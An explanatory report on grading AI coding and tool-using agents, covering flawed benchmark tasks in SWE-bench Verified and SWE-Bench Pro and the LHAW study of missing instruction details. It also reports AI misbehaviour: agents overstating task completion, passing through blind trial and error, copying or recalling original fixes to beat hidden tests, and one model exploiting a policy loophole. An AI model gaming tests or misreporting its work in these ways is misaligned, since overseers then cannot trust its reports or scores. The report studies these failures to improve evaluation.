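# Separating instruction quality from execution quality when grading AI agents

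## Why one score cannot tell a bad instruction from bad work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, that works through a task over many steps. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, describe agents as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that use language models to reason, plan and act. A person gives the agent an instruction, and the agent acts on it to produce a result, such as a repaired program or a booked flight. The result depends on both how well the person explained the job and how well the agent did it, so it can vary between people using the same agent and between agents given the same instruction. Grading normally records only the result, so it mixes these two influences.

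### How agents are graded

Grading usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring each one. Coding benchmarks tend to score the finished code with hidden tests, which are automatic checks the agent cannot see. The widely used SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real problem reports in Python projects on GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that already passed.

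Plenty of work has no such test. Nobody can write a simple automatic check for whether a market report is thorough, so developers may use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Anthropic recommends comparing these judges closely with human experts, because the judges' verdicts can vary from run to run, especially when the criteria are vague. Developers also train reward models on human preferences and use those models' scores to train other models, so a mistaken score shapes how the next model behaves as well as distorting a ranking.

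The usual summary figure is the pass rate, the share of tasks with a passing result. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators often repeat each task. Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts passes, while the stricter pass^3 requires all three to pass. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task scores about 98% on pass@3 and 42% on pass^3. The choice of measure also matters when instructions are unclear. If a request has two plausible readings and the agent picks one at random each time, it will pick the grader's reading at least once in three attempts about 88% of the time, without working out what the person wanted.

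Mohammadi and colleagues note a complaint that task completion gives little detail about why agents fail, but it remains the main measure.

### What the person said and what the person needed

The instruction is everything the user tells the agent to do, including any attached rules or context. Execution is everything the agent does after receiving it, including exploring, asking, acting and checking. Because asking is part of execution, blame is harder to assign when a user writes a poor instruction, since the agent can still be at fault for not asking about it.

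The true requirements are the conditions the result must meet to be what the person needs, whether or not anyone stated them. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the stated and the true requirements the specification gap. In its running example, payments at an online shop's checkout often time out, and the user tells the agent to build a retry module that submits them again. But the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will charge customers twice. The user needed one charge per order and did not know this was at risk.

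In the formal version, each true requirement is a yes-or-no check *r* on the finished state of the project, *x*, and success *U* is the product of all the checks:

*U*(*x*) = *r*₁(*x*) × *r*₂(*x*) × … × *r*ₙ(*x*)

When requirement scores are multiplied together, one unmet requirement makes the total score zero, however well the agent handled the rest. The score is zero whether the user stated that requirement or never thought of it.

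Instructions can be incomplete, ambiguous or misleading. An order for a birthday cake is incomplete if it doesn't mention the child's nut allergy. "Book a table for next Friday", said on a Wednesday, is ambiguous because it could mean in two days or in nine. A request for a new laptop battery is clear but misleading if the real problem is a broken charger.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators plant similar faults in coding and database tasks. One task is to count quick pit stops, but it gives no time limit for "quick". Another concerns countries in the Middle East, and people disagree about which countries those are. A third is contradictory because it calls for figures on northern California schools but names schools in the south.

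*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have several complete answers that the agent could deliver, from requests that lack critical information, which the agent cannot solve until it obtains that information. In practice, the distinction quickly becomes less clear. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail may instead leave a gap that the agent can notice.

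### Where the missing requirement was

Blame depends heavily on whether the agent could have got hold of what the instruction lacked, and from where.

Sometimes a requirement exists only in the user's head. Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks so that the agent cannot search for the answer or reasonably guess it, and can get it only by asking a simulated person the right question. An agent that fails because it didn't ask has executed badly, but if it had no one to ask, the same failure would be the fault of whoever wrote the instruction.

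The payment case is different, because the logs were in the project all along. The user's instruction was incomplete, but an agent that never opened the logs, or opened them and drew no conclusion, is partly responsible for the double charges. This seems to be common. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, and judged that the agent could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. They made that judgement in hindsight, and a requirement looks easier to infer once someone has stated it. Even allowing generously for this, the user's omission would be a weak excuse for the agent in many of those sessions.

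Other requirements do not exist yet. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which presents a method for training models to help users work out what they want, starts from the premise that people are often vague because they have not formed an intention. If they do not know what tone they want in a piece of writing, asking them will not help and the files will not contain the answer, so it makes sense to show them some options. A grader that marks the first draft as a failure penalizes the agent for missing a target that did not exist when it started. The specification gap also becomes hard to measure, because measuring it requires a fixed set of true requirements.

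### Four combinations, each with a pass and a fail

Instructions and execution can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. A single score can't show which combination occurred, because any of the four can produce either a good or a bad result.

| | Good execution | Bad execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Good instruction** | Normally passes; fails if the grader rejects a valid solution | Normally fails; can pass after blind trial and error |
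| **Bad instruction** | Passes if the agent finds or asks for what is missing; fails if its sensible reading is not the grader's | Normally fails; passes on a lucky guess |

A clear instruction does not guarantee good work. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), a paper on holding agents to their specifications, describes an understanding-execution gap, in which an agent understands a requirement but still does not meet it. The agent's own report cannot settle whether the instruction or the work was at fault, because agents in that paper declared their tasks complete at rates 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points above the official pass rates.

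Poor work also passes. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent, for example, retried blindly, broke things it had already fixed, or skipped verification. The share ranged from 0.5% for one model to 23.2% for another. These figures depend on the researchers' choice of cut-off and on a scoring formula that partly rewards resemblance to other successful runs, so 10.7% is better read as a rough estimate than as a count of undeserved passes. The spread between models is harder to dismiss, and pass rates do not show it.

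An agent given a bad instruction can also pass by guessing correctly. Suppose it gets the request for quick pit stops, assumes a limit of three seconds without telling anyone, and happens to be right. Trinh and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks give this agent the same score as one that asked for the limit. To guard against such guesses, they discarded any task that reference models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking.

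A grader can also fail an agent that interpreted its instruction sensibly. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, raised the possibility that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while its tests check only one location. An agent could then fail, as Anthropic puts it, "through no fault of its own", and audits of coding benchmarks look for faults of this kind. Pu and colleagues found a more clear-cut case when they deleted details from tasks to make them unclear. Deleting the age range from a request for a list of users aged 18 to 34 produces a clear instruction for a different task, and the original grader fails an agent that correctly returns all users. In one batch of 233 altered tasks, they classed 18 as new tasks of this sort and discarded them.

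Even the top left corner of the table has its failures. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better solution than the one the grader expected. (An airline might take a different view of that outcome.)

Researchers separate these cases mainly with a full-information control, in which the same agent runs the same task with every requirement stated. If the agent still fails, missing information cannot be the whole explanation. If it passes with the full instruction but keeps failing with the partial one, the missing information caused its failures. Trinh and colleagues accept a task only if at least one model passes close to 90% of the time once it has all the answers. Liu and colleagues compared 13 earlier benchmarks on related problems and found a matched version of this control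 in only four.

A control of this kind measures how much the missing information lowered performance. It does not settle whether the instruction or the agent was at fault, since the agent with the partial instruction may have been able to find the missing information by asking a user or reading logs.

### Dividing the credit when both improve

Suppose someone has run every version of a task, with a vague and a clear instruction and with a weak and a strong agent. These success rates are invented:

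| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague instruction** | 10% | 20% |
| **Clear instruction** | 30% | 80% |

Success rises by 70 points, from 10% with the weaker agent and the unclear instruction to 80% with the better agent and the clear instruction. The number of those points credited to the instruction changes by 40 depending on which improvement comes first. If we improve the instruction first, success rises from 10% to 30%, and the better agent then raises it to 80%, which credits 20 points to the instruction and 50 to the agent. If we improve the agent first, success rises from 10% to 20%, and the clear instruction then raises it to 80%, which credits 10 points to the agent and 60 to the instruction.

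The cause is interaction, meaning that the effect of a better instruction depends on which agent receives it. Clarifying the instruction adds 20 points with the weak agent and 60 with the strong one, while improving the agent alone adds 10. The extra 40 points appear only when both improve, so all 40 are credited to whichever improvement comes second. If the clear instruction and the strong agent together had reached only 40%, there would be no interaction, and both orders would credit 20 points to the instruction and 10 to the agent.

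A common solution is the averaged split, which game theorists call the Shapley value. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. The instruction gets (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 points and the agent gets (50 + 10) / 2 = 30. With two factors, this splits the 40 shared points equally. The shares always add up to the total, and the rule treats the factors alike. But the equal split is a convention, and nothing in the four success rates shows that half of the shared points belong to each side.

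Statisticians Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reach the same arithmetic by a different method in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*. They classify each case by what would have happened under each combination of two causes. If both causes were active, they share responsibility equally, and if only one was active, it takes all of it. Of the 80 points of success in the bottom right corner of the invented table, their formula gives 40 (50%) to the instruction, 30 (37.5%) to the agent and 10 (12.5%) to neither, because some tasks would have succeeded anyway. The derivation assumes that neither a better instruction nor a better agent ever turns a success into a failure, but the flight-booking loophole suggests how a more capable agent might do so.

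Luo and colleagues also show how much the division of responsibility depends on the rule used. Their main example is lung cancer in a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. They apply three rules to the same four disease rates. The equal-split rule assigns about 52% of the responsibility to smoking and 46% to asbestos. A rule that is harsher on workplace hazards assigns 56% to 57% to asbestos, while one that is harsher on smoking assigns 61% to 62% to smoking.

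The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the underlying objection in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men lay bricks, one can fairly count the bricks each of them laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He adds that when causes interact, any division of variation between them holds only for the sample studied, because it depends on the mix of cases. In the invented table, likewise, the choice of agent changes the score by 50 points on a benchmark of clear instructions but by only 10 on a benchmark of vague ones, from which a reader could conclude that agents hardly differ.

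Philosophers disagree about whether it means anything to divide causal contribution into shares. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, imagine one co-author who had the essential idea, another who put in most of the hours and a third who wrote most of the words. They say that before asking who contributed more, one must specify more of what. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, answer that people do reason about causes in degrees, and that degrees help scientists decide which causes deserve attention first. This disagreement concerns single events, so it applies to splitting the blame for one failed run. It does not extend to a pass rate, which describes a population of runs, and Baron and colleagues find it plausible that one type of cause can be stronger than another across a population.

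The four success rates are more useful for a practical decision than any split of them between instruction and agent. A user who has the weak agent and a vague instruction, and can change only one, gains 20 points by rewriting the instruction and 10 by switching agents. If the user already has the strong agent, the same rewrite adds 60 points.

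## Coding benchmarks that counted unclear tasks as agent failures

Coding benchmarks have the best-documented cases of agents failing because of faulty tasks, since several teams have reviewed the tasks one by one. Most of that work concerns SWE-bench, its screened subset SWE-bench Verified, and a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

### How a bug report becomes a graded task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from the records of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. Users report bugs or request features by opening issues, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept. From about 90,000 pull requests, the team selected those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and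 after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. The hidden tests are those that failed before the original fix and passed after it, plus existing tests of older features.

Someone wrote the issue to tell the project's developers about a problem, but a developer wrote the tests separately to confirm one particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent cannot read. Tests made for one solution can reject another that works just as well, even though Jimenez and colleagues counted it as a strength that agents could find solutions different from the original.

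OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that the code ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to phase out the setting, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words they chose. An agent that resolves the user's complaint by making the setting work fails the test.

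OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could do software work on their own, and suspected that tasks like this made the models look weaker than they were. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how far the tests would reject valid solutions, and OpenAI removed any task that even one of them rated 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some sound ones, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified.

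GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified, the screened set, using the best-performing set of tools for each. Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the original benchmark had counted unavoidable failures against the agent.

### Narrow tests and wide tests

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks so flawed that even a very capable model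 or person would find them extremely hard or impossible to pass. Of the 138, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other faults.

A narrow test requires a detail of the solution that the task description doesn't specify. One task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, which includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue reports that the diagrams ignore type hints, the notes programmers add to say what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. An agent can make the diagrams show type hints and still fail, because the tests crash if the function is missing. The agent had no reason to create a function with that name. It could not have found the name in the project, since the function did not exist before the fix, and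 it could not ask anyone.

A wide test checks for something the description never mentions. The sympy library does algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* that satisfy

*x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*)

meaning that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a* exactly, then *x* = 0 is a solution, and the issue reports that the function misses it. With *n* = 5, *a* = 289 and *p* = 17, for instance, the function should return 0 and does not. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other reported problems, and the hidden tests cover all three. The agent receives only the report about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often added the zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two problems.

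The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all of Verified. OpenAI chose those tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so they would naturally include a higher share of tasks that reject correct answers. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of the full 500. That would be the rate for the whole benchmark if the other 362 tasks, which the audit did not cover, were all sound.

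Two other teams did cover all 500 tasks. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read every task by hand and found that in 68 of them (13.6%) the issue and the accepted fix did not match. The mismatch rate was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, and 5.7% among those that more than 100 agents had solved. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models as judges and flagged 23% of tasks for tests that go beyond the description. The two teams counted different faults. Wang and colleagues included fixes that were themselves buggy or incomplete, but recorded only one task whose tests require exact wording that the issue never gives. Aggarwal and Hu treat that fault as a standard example of an over-strict test. Together, the results suggest that roughly a seventh to a quarter of Verified is faulty, depending on the definition.

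According to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, the original SWE-bench team would not call the benchmark exhausted until scores reached 87% to 95%. But if nobody can fairly pass the 82 tasks, the highest fair score is 83.6%, which leaves less room for improvement than that range would allow.

### Whether the rejected work was any good

A test might be able to reject a correct solution even if no agent ever wrote one, so Aggarwal and Hu then checked real failed attempts to see whether any agent had.

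The judges saw only the description and the tests. They had to decide whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write if they had read the description but not the tests. A task was flagged only if both judges thought some reasonable fix would fail. On 206 tasks classified as faulty or sound based on earlier evidence, the pair caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best public entries on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

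That gap could mean that the flagged tasks are just harder. So Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests where they demanded something the description left open, and then regraded 2,186 patches (sets of code changes) that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening any test will let more patches pass, even if the test was fair, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed patches passed.

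Counting every rescued patch as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each leading entry's score, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound, and the true figure may be much lower. A patch can pass a loosened test and still be wrong in the part the test no longer checks. For example, one loosened pylint test would accept any absolute file path containing "pylint". The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the judging was only partly independent. Still, patches on flagged tasks passed about twice as often as those in the comparison group, which is hard to explain if the agents had simply done bad work.

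### Passes that depended on memory

Unclear tasks also produce passes that are weak evidence of skill. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, which matches Django's public release notes. It concluded that the hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

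The model had in effect recalled the missing requirement from its training data. SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, so models have often seen the answers during training. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Gemini supplied the corrected line of code and its position in the file when given little more than a task's ID number.

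Remembering a project helps a model most when the task's instructions are unclear. A model can work out the answer to a clear task from the description, but remembering the project's history is close to the only way to pass the Django task. The 31 unlikely passes account for 6.2 percentage points on Verified, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI's evidence for recall is strong in the Django case but weaker for the other 30, where the model may have guessed well or picked up hints from the surrounding code. Mia Glaese, who leads several research teams at OpenAI, told Latent Space that the benchmark was starting to measure whether an agent could "correctly guess how to name a specific function".

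Passing the tests does not guarantee usable work either. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the automatic grades with the judgement of project maintainers. It sent maintainers only the patches that had passed, and assumed they would have rejected all the failures, on the grounds that human screening had already removed most unfair tests from Verified. Aggarwal and Hu's results cast doubt on that assumption, so the comparison probably catches undeserved passes much better than undeserved failures.

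### SWE-Bench Pro and the same problem again

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had designed to avoid unclear tasks (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Each task description comes with a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests will call. If a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements are supposed to include that message.

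The designers tested models with and without these additions. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with the full description and 8.4% with only the basic problem statement, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Comparison with this full-information control shows that around two thirds of the passes depended on the added text. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions that were built differently. The scores alone cannot confirm that, because an agent with less information may also build the wrong thing.

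OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these then went through two separate reviews. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's report to July 8, 2026.

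In one review, investigator agents could open each project, run its tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. A description that seems vague by itself may be clear from the neighbouring code and the project's conventions, so this access let the investigators separate ambiguity that an agent ought to resolve from true underspecification, where a requirement appears nowhere and nobody could reasonably infer it. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this is a share of the whole public set. It may be somewhat low, since neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

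The reviewers sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests enforce details of the solution that the description does not specify. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Low-coverage tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

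According to footnotes to the audit, "overly strict tests" is a new name for narrow tests, and "underspecified prompts" is a new name for wide tests. The second change moves the blame from the grader to the instruction, although the defect is the same. The sympy task could be repaired equally well by deleting the tests for the two extra problems or by adding those problems to the description. The fault is a mismatch between instruction and grader, so any tally of "bad instructions" against "bad tests" depends partly on the choice of label. With a real user, the matter could be settled by finding out what the person needed, but a task assembled from an old pull request offers only a record of what one developer happened to build.

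A score of 80.3% is also surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. If 30% were impossible, nobody could score above 70%. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests, however, and those are easier to pass than they should be. Setting them aside gives the following:

| | Review with investigator agents | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Main fault is weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
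| Broken in another way | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Highest score if agents fail all of the row above | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The top score is still 3.6 to 5.0 points higher than a model could get by passing only the sound tasks. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that one review considered unfair, or 36 by the other review's count, and more if it failed any sound ones. An agent can evidently pass many of the "broken" tasks with a lucky guess. Some models also copied solutions from the project's history, and The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had dropped Pro from its coding index in June for that reason. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that one leading model had copied original fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it passed only 237 of those tasks once they blocked its access.

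### Repairing the tasks, and what that leaves out

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published in October 2026, is in effect the benchmark makers' reply. Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. Unclear descriptions account for only some of these 480 changes. About half (247) concerned the grading software or the environment in which the agent's code runs, and 141 concerned requirements that the tests enforced but the description omitted.

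They repaired the instructions and left the tests unchanged. If a hidden test checked a behaviour, the description had to state that behaviour without explaining how the original developer achieved it. They dropped a task if stating the requirement would have given away the solution. To check a rewritten description, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the rewrite only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is a sensible test because it shows that someone can succeed with the text alone.

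One repaired task comes from `vuls`, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. Agents listed a Mac application as "Sample.app", a reasonable reading of the description, but the test expected "Sample", so every attempt failed. Dan and colleagues added a phrase saying to drop the ".app" ending, and all five systems they compared then solved the task. Eighteen of the 27 instruction repairs they examined this way were to tasks that every earlier setup had failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

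On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Most of the top systems' remaining failures on the old leaderboard seem to have come from flaws in the tasks. Claude Opus 5 may still have solved some tasks from memory, since the original fixes were public before the developers trained these models, and blocking internet access during the test doesn't prevent recall.

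Repairing or dropping unclear tasks lets developers learn about an agent from its failures. Faulty tasks also affect some agents more than others. When Wang and colleagues removed their 68 mismatched tasks from Verified, 84 of the 131 agents changed rank, though mostly by one or two places. Newly written tasks still need checking. *TestJack* (2026), another audit, found underspecified descriptions in 29 of the 113 tasks (25.7%) in DeepSWE, the benchmark that replaced Pro in the Artificial Analysis index. In the two it examined closely, the official tests did not check the disputed detail, so the ambiguity did not lower the agents' scores.

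The objection to this policy is that real requests are often unclear, and handling them is part of the job. Deng and colleagues, who designed Pro, acknowledge that real software tasks can be underspecified, and describe their benchmark as testing whether agents can carry out a detailed request "rather than their ability to resolve ambiguity". Scale Labs' page about the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists the removal of ambiguous issues as a fault of earlier benchmarks. Olivia Watkins, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the Verified audit, told Latent Space that she would like future tests to include slightly underspecified problems, to see whether models make reasonable design decisions.

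The rule behind V2 removes more of this work than necessary. OpenAI's reviewers counted a missing requirement as a defect only if an agent could not reasonably infer it, whereas Dan and colleagues state every behaviour that the tests check, including any that a careful agent would have found by reading the code. Their near-perfect scores therefore show that agents can build what a complete description specifies, which is a narrower skill than users rely on when they write a two-line request.

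Keeping the unclear tasks unchanged would not have measured the wider skill of handling unclear requests, though. The agent could not ask anyone what the tasks meant, and it could pass the tests through a lucky guess or a remembered release note as well as through careful investigation. Measuring this skill requires tasks that deliberately leave out details and give the agent some way to find out what is missing. Other researchers have since made such tasks by removing details from SWE-Bench Pro.

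## Testing whether a missing detail matters

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI made some of those tasks for LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), which they released in February 2026. They remove part of an instruction and check whether agents still succeed, so they don't have to judge from the wording alone whether the missing detail matters.

### Choosing what to remove

In the first of three phases, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) splits an instruction into segments, the smallest removable pieces of information. The segments cover goals (what to produce), constraints (rules or thresholds), inputs (where to find data and tools), and context (background such as company jargon).

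The model then gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes if the agent uses a wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they give a priority for removal:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In one payroll task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates office work at a software company, the agent must combine `april-attendance-data.csv` with a list of salary rates, calculate each employee's earnings and save them in `april-payroll.xlsx`. Using the wrong attendance file would ruin the result, but the agent could find the right one by listing the folder, so the attendance filename scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The agent can't guess the exact output filename, so `april-payroll.xlsx` scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and is the better candidate for removal.

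In the second phase, the model rewrites the instruction, deleting one or more of these segments or making them vaguer. Each altered instruction is called a variant, and the released benchmark uses only variants with one or two segments deleted. The scores are predictions, so in the third phase agents attempt each variant three times, and the results determine its label.

### Four labels and one overlap

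The label depends on the number of successful runs and the number of distinct end states. An end state is the list of checkpoints (partial goals) that a run had passed and failed by the time it finished. The definitions are:

- **Outcome-critical:** no successes.
- **Divergent:** at least one success, and more than one end state.
- **Benign:** at least one success, and only one end state.
- **New task:** no successes, and only one end state.

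Suppose the payroll instruction loses its output filename, and the grader checks three things: the agent read the right attendance file (A), the earnings are correct (B) and the output file has the expected name (C). With invented results, the labels work like this:

| Checkpoints passed in each of three runs | Successes | Distinct end states | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABC, ABC | 3 | 1 | Benign |
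| ABC, AB, AB | 1 | 2 | Divergent |
| AB, A, none | 0 | 3 | Outcome-critical |
| AB, AB, AB | 0 | 1 | Outcome-critical or new task |

The last row fits two definitions. Pu and colleagues' published code restricts "outcome-critical" to variants with differing end states, but a variant then has no label if every run fails in the same way without completing a new task.

In these cases, an LLM judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, reads the altered instruction and the agents' final responses. It decides whether all the runs reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the task as now written. If three agents calculated the earnings correctly and saved them as `payroll.xlsx`, they did everything the altered instruction required, so the judge should call it a new task and the variant is discarded. If all three misread the salary rates in the same way, they also share an end state, but they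 did not complete the task, so the variant should be kept.

The judge is needed because runs with the same end state failed the same checks but may have produced quite different files. However, the judge relies on the agents' final responses, which are often too optimistic.

### What agents did without the detail

Pu and colleagues first ran agents on the original tasks as a full-information control. For SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas (a benchmark of tasks that require outside tools and services), they kept only tasks that every reference model had solved at least once in three attempts. This filter should also have excluded many of SWE-Bench Pro's defective tasks.

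They had to be less strict with TheAgentCompany because agents rarely finish a whole task there. They accepted tasks on which the reference models passed at least half the checkpoints on average. The 13 tasks they chose included four that no reference model had fully solved. If no agent can finish a task, every variant of it has zero successes and can be labelled outcome-critical even if the missing detail made no difference.

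The final benchmark has 285 variants, with 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. Pu and colleagues chose that mix, so the average fall in scores does not measure how often a careless omission matters in ordinary use.

They tested five models from late 2025, now about a year old. In half of the experiment, agents could put questions to a simulated user, a language model that had seen the full instruction. These are the pass@3 rates on MCP-Atlas:

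| Model | Full instruction | One segment missing | One missing, can ask | Two segments missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

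Removing a second segment lowered every model's score, and letting the models ask the user questions recovered much of the loss. When they could ask, four of the five models scored higher with two segments missing than with one. Pu and colleagues suggest that asking helps more when the user has more to supply, which would explain a larger gain but not a higher final score. More likely, the final scores are higher because the two sets of scores come from different tasks, 38 with one segment missing and 62 with two.

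The gains from asking probably overstate how much it would help in ordinary use. Along with the tool, the agents received a note saying that the task "may be missing critical information" and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Users rarely give such a warning. Even with the note, agents recovered much less on the other two benchmarks, where average pass@3 rose from 30% to 37% on TheAgentCompany and from 73% to 79% on SWE-Bench Pro.

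### Gain per question

Questions interrupt people, so Pu and colleagues also divide the improvement in pass@3 by the total number of questions asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but Sonnet asked 186 questions over 300 runs (0.17 points per question), while GPT-5.2 asked about 480 (0.07 points per question).

By this measure, GPT-5.2 asks too many questions. An LLM judge flagged 38% of its question-asking runs on MCP-Atlas for excessive or unnecessary questions, the highest share of the five models. The Gemini models ask too few. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash asked none, and Gemini 3 Pro asked in 12% of runs. But asking helped GPT-5.2 on that benchmark, where it asked in 81% of runs and its score rose 22 points to 91%, slightly above its score with full instructions.

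A high gain per question can also come from asking very little. Gemini 3 Pro had the best figure in the whole experiment, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, from a total improvement of only 4.8 points. Small gains may not come from the questions at all, since Gemini 3 Flash's average checkpoint score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 7 points without a single question. (Ask-F1, a measure used with HiL-Bench, looks instead at whether the questions were relevant and how many of the gaps they closed.)

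The gain from each extra question also shrinks as the agent asks more. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that its user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points in checkpoint score. With no such description it asked 186 and gained 23.3, and with a supervisor waiting to answer it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 to 186 questions added about 0.11 points per question, and going from 186 to 266 added about 0.03. Whether the last 80 questions were too many also depends on the value of the supervisor's time, which gain per question doesn't measure.

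### Vague wording against deletion

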